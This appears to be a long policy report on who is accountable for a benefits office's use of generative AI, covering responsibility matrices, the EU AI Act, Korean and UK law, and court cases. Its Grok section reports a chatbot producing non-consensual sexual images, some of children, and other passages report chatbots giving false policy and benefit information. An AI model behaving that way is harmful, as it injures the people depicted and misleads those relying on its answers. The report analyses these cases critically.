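| Task | Public tool | Embedded application | API-based system | Locally hosted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm tests | Provider | Supplier | Developer | Office |
| Accuracy on the office's own documents | Office, using invented letters only | Office | Office | Office |
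| Bias in how it treats claimants | Office | Office | Office | Office |
| Building and testing filters | Provider | Supplier | Office | Office |
| Access limits | Office | Office | Office | Office |
| Logging | Office | Supplier | Office | Office |
| Output review | Office | Office | Office | Office |
| Stopping the service | Office | Office | Office | Office |

The office is accountable in 26 of the 32 cells. Much of the difference between modes is in who does the work and how much of it the office can do, rather than in who is accountable. For example, the supplier of an embedded assistant may run the accuracy test, but only the office knows which facts in a claimant's letter affect the award.

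General harm tests are the hardest to assign to one party when a model is hosted locally. The developer knows the model far better than a benefits office does and has probably tested it already, but can't see which version the office runs or how the office has changed it. The office is accountable, but it can read the developer's published results and check that they apply to its version instead of repeating the tests. If it has altered the model, it can hire a specialist. If no credible results exist and it can't afford a specialist, it should choose another model.

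In an API-based system, the developer is accountable for testing the model, and the office is accountable for testing what it has built around the model. For example, the Government Digital Service put GOV.UK Chat through hostile testing and then added an output filter.

The office should run the bias tests, for the reason IMDA gives. One method in the Starter Kit is to change a selected attribute and compare the results. The office could take an invented letter, change the claimant's name or the standard of English, and see whether the summary still includes the rent increase and the son's departure. A supplier could run the same test, but it would need the office to say which differences matter. The office can also test a public tool this way, but it can do little about a bad result except restrict what staff use the tool for.

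The supplier of an embedded application is responsible for logging because only the product can record every exchange, and the office can require this in the contract. The Cloud Security Alliance says every service agreement should include terms on logging and monitoring. The office still has to switch logging on where it is optional and decide how long to keep the records. Microsoft, for example, stores Copilot prompts and responses in the user's mailbox and lets the customer set the retention period. The office usually can't see a public tool's logs, so if it needs a record, it has to tell staff to save the prompt and the answer.

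Making the office accountable for output review gives it a reason to find out how long a proper check takes. The UK guidance makes users responsible for checking what they rely on, and here the user is the caseworker who reads the draft. But a caseworker with two minutes per letter can't compare a summary with a four-page original. If the caseworker were accountable, the office could save time by raising the caseload and then blame individuals for the mistakes.

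The last row concerns only the office's own use of the system. A provider or supplier can withdraw a service from everyone without asking the office, but it can't know that a particular run of benefit letters has gone wrong.

In the table, a small public body is responsible for almost everything and companies with thousands of engineers for very little, which may seem too lenient on suppliers. This is partly because the eight tasks are the deployer's view of the work. They leave out the choice of training data, the security of the model's parameters and the accuracy of the supplier's own claims, which are other parties' responsibilities. The concern is still partly justified, because an office can be accountable for accuracy but unable to get the supplier to fix a fault, and then its only real power is to stop using the product.

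### How far the cloud comparison holds

The cloud arrangements work because the layers are fairly independent. A bad application on rented machines does not change how the provider's disks store data, so the provider can test the disks and publish results that every customer can rely on. Some parts of an AI system are similarly independent, including the data centre, the login system and the encryption of stored prompts. For these, the benefits office can sensibly accept an auditor's report.

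The model's behaviour is different, because it depends on text from other layers. The office's system prompt, the passages its search retrieves and the claimant's words all affect what the model writes. Microsoft similarly says that users' input influences the result much more than it would in ordinary software. The developer tests the model with its own prompts, so the results may not hold with the office's.

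Parts that pass their own tests can also fail in combination. If the office's privacy filter removes the date the claimant's son moved out along with the dates of birth, the model can still correctly summarise the text it receives, but the summary will lack that date. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the problem, and testing the filter would reveal it only if someone had thought to include that kind of date. The surest way to find it is to put whole letters through the whole system and compare the results with the originals. Accuracy on the office's own documents therefore needs an owner separate from the owners of the parts.

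As cloud customers buy more of a system, they can hand over more of the maintenance and, largely, the filtering, as they expect, but not more of the output review. They may even need to do more accuracy testing. An office that bought a finished product has fewer ways to find the cause of an error, so it may need more trial letters to discover where the product is unreliable.

The comparison is still useful for deciding who should handle security tasks, such as patching a server. AI Verify Foundation noted that cloud companies had begun by applying it to security controls, and called this a good start. But it is a poor guide to who should catch errors in what a model produces, such as a mistake in a letter.

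### Failures that cross the boundaries

Some researchers doubt that dividing a system into parts can produce accountability. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, argues that many algorithmic systems are the joint product of several organisations linked by flows of data. Each organisation can see only a little way along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A benefits office, for example, may know its supplier but not whose model the supplier uses or which other companies handle the text on the way.

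For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. The engineers often felt that the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their power or their job, and that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with them. Modular design encourages this, because an engineer who makes a general-purpose component can honestly say that the harm depends on how others use it, and a customer can honestly say that it didn't make the component. The interviews show how conscientious staff can arrive at this attitude, though a sample of 27 can't show how common it is.

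Companies sometimes try to deny responsibility for even their own systems. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, as the Coalition for Secure AI recounts. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

The coalition presents its framework as a way to stop parties from blaming one another. When something goes wrong, it says, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. It argues that if every component has an accountable party from the start, people can instead ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns the fix?" In its worked example of an attack on a customer-service chatbot, the model provider, platform, application developer and deploying organisation are each responsible for a control.

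This is a reasonable answer to Widder and Nafus. An engineer whose name is next to "input validation" on the chart can't easily treat it as someone else's job. The coalition doesn't provide evidence that organisations with such a chart resolve incidents faster, but the framework was published in May 2026, so there has been little time to collect any.

It is a weaker answer to Cobbe, Veale and Singh, because the coalition's question assumes that some layer's controls failed and that somebody can tell which. Suppose the benefits office builds its application on a cloud platform and uses the platform's search tool to find rules. The office has uploaded this year's rules but left last year's in the same folder. The search returns the old page because it matches the claimant's question more closely, and the model drafts a clear reply that is faithful to that page. The platform can show that its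 search works as described, the developer can show that the model stuck to its source, and the office can show that it uploaded the right rules.

A table from the Coalition for Secure AI assigns each kind of text entering a model to an accountable party. But it lists accountability for documents retrieved on a platform service, where this failure occurs, as "shared", which departs from the framework's own rule of naming one party. The office's matrix would at least make clear that the office should have looked for the fault, because it is accountable for accuracy on its own documents. A test with questions about recently changed rules might have found it.

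Finding the cause afterwards can be just as difficult. The platform may hold the search records, the developer may hold the model's records, and the office may have only the finished letter. The coalition recommends updated contracts, rehearsals of incidents with suppliers, and a committee that spans all the layers. These would help a large organisation, but a small office that buys a standard product may find that the supplier won't attend a rehearsal or change its terms.

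An AI agent may call on other agents and on tools belonging to several organisations, which makes it harder to trace an action to one component. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) therefore introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. Singapore takes a similar position in its guidance on agents, which the authorities updated on 20 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* summarises the position as humans being ultimately accountable.

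There is a good case for giving every system an owner of this kind, whether or not it uses agents. The owner would be responsible for the combined result, and each party in the matrix would answer to the owner for its part. In the public sector, this fits the UK rule that the organisation is always responsible for the output. The office would also be responsible for the old rules in the folder from the first day, and could leave its argument with the platform until claimants have received corrected letters.

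An owner of the whole system could easily end up taking the blame for everybody else. To prevent this, the owner needs a way to see past the accountability horizon. The contract terms that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends would provide part of this, since they include notice of changes, incident procedures and a right to audit. The coalition leaves penalties, liability and compensation to contracts, policy and the law, so its chart alone would not oblige the platform to pay for the corrected letters.

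It also would not compensate the claimant. AI Verify Foundation noted in 2024 that some developers had begun to cover customers against certain claims, such as breach of copyright, but this would not help a claimant who has spent money she now has to repay. For harms that no agreed allocation covers, the foundation suggested studying no-fault insurance, which some US states use for motor accidents. Under such insurance, the claimant could recover her loss without first proving whether the search tool, the model or the office's folder had caused it.

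## Checking which duties the law fixes

The benefits office and its supplier can divide the work however they like, but their agreement binds only them, not the regulator or the claimant. A regulator pursues whichever party the statute names. If the contract assigns the supplier a task that is legally the office's, the office still has to pay any fine, though it may be able to recover its losses from the supplier.

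The most detailed of the relevant laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus. To see how it works, suppose that the benefits office is in an EU country. (A British office might not escape it entirely. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act also covers providers outside the EU if the output of their system is used inside it, and some British pensioners live in Spain.)

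### Providers and deployers

The Act gives most duties to the "provider" and fewer to the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, so the deployer's duties fall on the office, not the caseworker who reads the drafts.

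Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The Act treats the model and the system built around it separately, and each has its own provider.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an organisation can be a provider without selling anything. If the benefits office writes a system prompt, adds filters and a document search, and gives the result to its caseworkers under its own name, it has developed an AI system, even though another organisation trained the model. It is then both provider and deployer. If the Government Digital Service had built GOV.UK Chat in the EU, it would be the system's provider and Anthropic the model's provider. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the same split, in which the model's maker keeps the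 model duties and the company that integrates the model takes on the system duties.

Most people would call the office a deployer, and industry frameworks would call it an application developer or application provider. If a team reads in a supplier's guide that it is "the deployer" and then looks up the deployer's duties in the Act, it will find a fairly short list and may miss the much longer one that also applies to it.

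### What each role must do

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include some safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for certain listed uses. One listed use is evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits on behalf of a public authority, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data to train and test it, document how it works, and make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists a conformity assessment before release, a signed declaration, a CE mark and registration. The provider of a benefits system carries out the assessment itself, because biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act currently involves outside assessors. An office that builds its own benefits system would therefore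 do its own assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The office must follow the provider's instructions, check that the data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and stop using the system if the office has reason to think it presents a risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell claimants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. As a public authority, it can't use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. It must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

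Article 26 also requires the office to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office would struggle to argue that allowing them two minutes per letter gives them that support.

A general-purpose model provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training material. If the model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) puts the usual thresholds at 10²³ arithmetic operations in training for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. None of these duties requires the provider to test the model on letters from benefit claimants.

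Transparency duties apply even to systems that are not high-risk. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. If the office builds its system on an API, the office is the provider and has this duty. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the office may rely on marking built in by the model's developer, but must still demonstrate compliance. There are exceptions for short captions, translations and standard editing, and for material that stays inside an organisation. The exception for internal material wouldn't cover replies that the office sends to claimants.

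Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, so a spell-check doesn't count. The duty to label text would apply to a guide to housing benefit on the office's website, but probably not to a private reply to one claimant, which the office hasn't published.

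The Act has no general requirement to test whether an ordinary system's answers are right. A summary tool outside the high-risk category could leave the claimant's son out of every letter without breaching any of these provisions, as long as the office marked the text. The accuracy row of the office's matrix therefore has legal force only if the system is high-risk.

The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, so the office should start with its invented letters. The same provision expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

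### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways an organisation can become, under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose is the easiest one to make by accident. Suppose a supplier sells a general assistant whose instructions and advertising describe only drafting and summarising. The office then tells caseworkers to use it to work out whether claimants have been overpaid. Without writing any code, the office may have become the provider of a high-risk system, with the testing and documentation duties that follow. It is less clear whether a single caseworker could cause this by typing an unwise question. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026)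 noted in June that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the Act, was still writing guidelines on responsibilities between companies and on substantial modification. Until better guidance is available, an office would be wise to put its permitted uses in writing.

Once the office becomes the provider, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system. The supplier must still cooperate, and since July 2026 the Act has specified that this includes sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. That is most of what an office would need to examine a product it didn't build.

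But the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. I expect many suppliers of general assistants to do so, since one sentence in the terms is enough. The office would then have a provider's duties but no right under this provision to the supplier's help.

A contract can also reassign duties when a company puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, because the rule for that case explicitly lets the parties allocate the obligations differently. The rules on modifying a system and changing its purpose don't include this option, so an office that alters a high-risk product can't use a contract to make the supplier its legal provider again.

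The Act makes a written agreement compulsory in one situation. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with whoever supplies its model, tools or services on the information and technical access it will receive. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. If an office downloads an open-weight model for such a system, the developer may not know that the office exists, and it is uncertain whether a standard licence would count as the written agreement.

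### When altering a model makes someone its provider

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model, for example by retraining it, becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission's suggested indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

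Developers don't always publish that figure. If the office can't find or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

Both numbers are far above the computation a benefits office would use. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model processes. If the office retrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, it would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower of the two substitute thresholds is some 23,000 times higher. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

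Computing power is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how much a model's behaviour has changed. A short retraining could improve the office's summaries, or undo much of the model's earlier safety training, while staying well below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that for changes too small to create a new model, neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must ensure that the altered model complies. After such a change, the developer's documentation may no longer describe the model the office runs.

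An unplanned change to a high-risk *system* is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it, regardless of how much computing power the change used. The same small retraining job could therefore make the office the provider of a system it had bought, while the developer remains the provider of the model.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

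Before the amendment, most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including marking the output of new generative systems |
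| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems; marking by generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including eligibility for benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date concerns systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin. The Act exempts these systems unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A supplier that launches in November 2027 and avoids redesigning its product could therefore delay compliance by more than two years in the public sector, and longer with private customers. This gives suppliers an unfortunate incentive not to redesign a system that omits household changes, even though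 they should.

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their consent. It divides responsibility between providers and deployers unusually clearly. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks this rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

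A business that uses an image generator to make advertisements does not breach the ban merely because the generator's filters are inadequate or because one bad image appears by accident. The provider is responsible for those filters. But a company that builds its own image application on an API is a provider too, and can't assume that the model developer's filters will be enough. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting people report abuse. An application builder can add the filtering and abuse reporting itself.

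The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that, the morning after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

### The office's four versions under the Act

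| Version | Office's role | Other companies' roles |
|---|---|---|
| Public tool | Deployer | The chatbot company is provider of the system, and often of the model |
| Embedded application | Deployer | The supplier is provider of the system; whoever trained the model is its provider |
| API-based system | Provider and deployer | The developer is provider of the model |
| Locally hosted system | Provider and deployer | The original developer is provider of the model, unless the office retrains it on an enormous scale |

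Article 25 can change the office's role in the first two rows. Whether the system is high-risk is a separate question that depends on what the office uses it for, not on how the office accesses the model.

For the claimant who asked whether she had to pay anything back, a system that works out the answer and drafts a reply is probably evaluating her entitlement, which would make it high-risk. Having a caseworker approve the draft wouldn't change that, because human involvement does not affect the classification, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains.

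A system that only summarises her letter is more likely to qualify for an exception. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* gives the Commission's examples of preparatory work that can be exempt from the high-risk category, such as classifying documents and reorganising information. This work qualifies only if the system does not assess the individual case or influence the decision. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, for instance by predicting which claimants are likely to have been overpaid.

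I have some doubts about treating a summary as merely preparatory. If it omits the son and the caseworker relies on it, the omission decides the case. An office that wants to use the exception should at least be able to show that its caseworkers read the original letters. It also has to write down its reasoning and register the system in a public database. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) describes the Commission's guidelines on these rules as still a draft, with a final version due by the end of that year.

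Running an open-weight model locally does not avoid these rules. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk, involve banned practices or carry transparency duties, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those exceptions cover nearly everything the benefits office might want to build.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

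South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses a different set of roles. It regulates "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop AI and those that use other people's AI to offer a product or service. A "user" is someone who receives the product or service. The Act also has a category for people the system affects, such as the claimant.

An organisation that buys a finished AI product for internal work is generally a user under Korean law, but under EU law it is a deployer with its own duties. If it builds a service on someone else's model and offers it to the public, it becomes an operator in Korea and a provider in the EU. A multinational that uses "deployer" in its internal matrix therefore needs to specify which jurisdiction's law it means.

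Korean operators must tell people in advance when a product uses generative AI, and must label its outputs. Those offering "high-impact" AI, which includes some decisions about access to public services, must also manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), very small by EU standards. The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would start imposing fines, so for most of 2026 companies have faced little immediate financial risk for ignoring these duties.

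The UK has no equivalent general law on AI. Its Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services based on what people can do with them, regardless of who trained the model. In a November 2024 letter to companies, the regulator Ofcom explained that a generative AI service may count as "user-to-user", like a social network, if users can share a chatbot's outputs with one another, or as a search service if it searches several websites or databases. Both kinds of service must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it, and those that children are likely to use have further duties. Services that publish generated pornography must check users' ages.

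A chatbot that does none of these things could fall outside the Act as Parliament passed it, even if it gave the same harmful answer as a chatbot the Act covers. In February 2026, a month after Ofcom began investigating X over images made with its chatbot Grok, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Anyone who relied on a chatbot being outside the Act should check the current law.

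The Online Safety Act is less of a concern for the benefits office because it exempts an organisation's internal services and many services that public bodies provide as part of their public functions. The Act also deals with illegal content and harm to children, so it would not help a claimant who received an inaccurate letter about her rent.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

That claimant would have to rely on older kinds of law. The best-known example is the Air Canada chatbot case, which the passenger won without using any law about AI.

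In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, took the trip and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

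The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, mostly online and without lawyers. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

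Rivers decided the claim under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline owed the duty because it was selling a service to a customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than another or check the chatbot against the rest of the site.

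The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

This last reasoning should worry any organisation that relies on links as a safeguard. A court might decide differently about GOV.UK Chat, because its reminder to check the links makes it less reasonable to rely on an answer without checking, but Rivers did not have to decide that.

People have sometimes read too much into the case. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia, and its limit for small claims was C$5,000. Air Canada produced little evidence, including about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, and the decision does not establish that the chatbot used generative AI. No supplier took part, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a supplier might owe the airline anything.

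The benefits office's legal position also differs from an airline's, because it isn't selling anything to the claimant and, in Britain, it can be difficult to sue a public authority for carelessness in carrying out its statutory functions. The claimant might do better to appeal the decision or complain to an ombudsman. Still, a court seems unlikely to let a public body blame its chatbot when a tribunal would not let an airline do so.

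In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the models. The judgment was open to appeal, and it concerned copyright rather than accuracy. Because the court emphasised simple prompts, a court could still decide differently when a user works hard to extract protected text. The ruling was about OpenAI's liability, so an office that published the lyrics on its own website could not use it as a defence.

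## Public tools: what the provider must do and what the user must check

The company that runs a public chatbot has usually trained the model too. If the chatbot tells someone how to make a weapon, only that company can fix the fault, and a benefits office that uses the chatbot can only complain or stop using it.

### What a system card covers

Providers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the company tested it and what safeguards it added. A card for a consumer chatbot typically reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round those refusals) succeed, and how the model did on tests for bias and false statements. It usually also covers whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

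OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives a useful example of testing for factual errors, although newer models have since replaced GPT-5. OpenAI took prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT, let the model search the web, and had another model check the claims in each answer. It found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's slower "thinking" version and in 11.6% of answers from the faster one.

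A caseworker can't apply either figure to a question about housing benefit, because both are averages over everything people ask ChatGPT, and the rate for British benefit rules could be much higher or lower. ChatGPT also chose between the two versions automatically, so a user might not have known which rate was relevant. Because the grader checked the claims in an answer, a summary that left out the claimant's son could have passed with no errors.

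The card is more useful for choosing between tools or ruling one out. For its own tasks, the office has to do what *AI Insights* calls profiling, which means trying the tool to see whether it responds as expected. The office could put thirty invented questions about changes in a household to the tool and compare its responses with answers an experienced caseworker wrote beforehand. This would show how well the tool handles those questions better than any card could.

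The provider also decides which tests to run and how strict its safeguards should be, and an office has little influence over a provider that decides badly.

### Grok's image editor

In December 2025 the company then called xAI let all users of its chatbot, Grok, generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Grok has its own account on the social network X, so people could post a photograph there and ask Grok to alter it. Many asked it to undress real people, including children.

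Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Not every such image shows a real person or lacks consent, so the 53% figure is a better measure of how people were using the tool than of crimes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

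The company first limited image generation to paying users, which, according to Virginia's lawsuit, "simply made that generation profitable". By 15 January X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures.

Those measures concerned the account on X, but Grok also has a separate app and website, where Virginia alleges that people could still make sexualised images of real people without their consent. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed *Wired* magazine's finding that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website. The finding does not show when users made the images. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that explicit images of real people made without their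 consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. No court has ruled on Virginia's allegation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a safeguard announced for one version of a chatbot also covers the others.

The difference between X and the app also affected what regulators could do. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February, it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content generally don't cover images a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI, including whether they had suitable safeguards.

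The investigations have been slow. According to the October update of Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached any findings. The European Commission began its own investigation in January, and in December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. By then the EU's separate ban on nudification systems had taken effect.

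Vergnolle's more useful criticism is that X had published three annual reports before the scandal without assessing Grok, even though EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Only the company could change that prompt, although outsiders could read it and object.

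The company has also blamed its users. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was suing a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other people were suing xAI, arguing that the provider was responsible. Both claims could be right, since a person can commit a crime with a tool that its maker should have built differently. But asking users to check outputs doesn't help here, because the person making the image wants it and only the provider's safeguards can stop them.

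### How often ordinary answers are wrong

Safeguards of this kind target harmful content. An answer that gives the wrong deadline for a benefit claim contains nothing offensive, illegal or visibly harmful for a content filter to block.

The largest UK test of such answers is CitizenQuery-UK, from the Open Data Institute (ODI) and American collaborators. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026) used a language model to turn 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 questions with expected answers. They based the phrasing on online forum posts and varied the imagined person's age, education, income and part of the UK. They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500.

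A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked the answers. It split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the expected answer supported each one. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the lower number. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. If an answer makes eight claims, six of them supported, and the expected answer has six facts, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.86.

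The models' mean scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The medians were higher, at 0.86 to 0.96, because most answers were good and some were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions, so users would rarely have seen a refusal in place of a bad answer. Showing a model three good examples first did not reliably help, since the mean score fell for six models and rose for five.

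These scores are not error rates, because a true statement missing from the expected answer counts against the model. The marking may also have been generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained and still had the highest mean score. If an expected answer had ten facts, the marker would have had to find support in them for roughly 20 claims. However, Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of the automatic judgments with people's and found only minor differences. They tested the models through APIs with a basic system prompt, so the consumer apps could do better or worse.

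The Open Data Institute gives examples of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. GPT-OSS-20B misstated the conditions for Guardian's Allowance, which could have stopped someone caring for an orphaned child from applying. All three are fairly small open-weight models, and the main consumer chatbots may not make these particular mistakes. An experienced caseworker would probably notice all three mistakes, but the person asking probably would not.

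The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, major inaccuracies in 20%, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The office shouldn't expect the same rates, because news changes faster than benefit rules and the products have changed since. The finding about sources is more relevant to it, because users may assume that a page linked beside a claim supports it.

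### The police report

The invented West Ham match in the West Midlands Police report is a simpler case, because anyone could have checked whether it took place. According to Gizmodo, West Ham played Olympiacos that day.

It is less clear which product invented it. Cooke, the MPs and the former chief constable all call the product Microsoft Copilot, which is the name of both a public chatbot and the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to minutes obtained by The JC, a Jewish newspaper, an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel on 17 September 2025 that the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. Office-based staff would get it, and the force was still working out what training they needed. The panel had asked about Copilot together with Microsoft 365, which suggests that the force was planning to use the office version. But the Home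 Affairs Committee later told the Commons that the force had been considering AI at the time and had not yet authorised it. A member of staff may therefore have used the public chatbot, or the office version before it was authorised.

The answer would matter much more for data protection than for accuracy, because the force could have checked either product's output in the same way.

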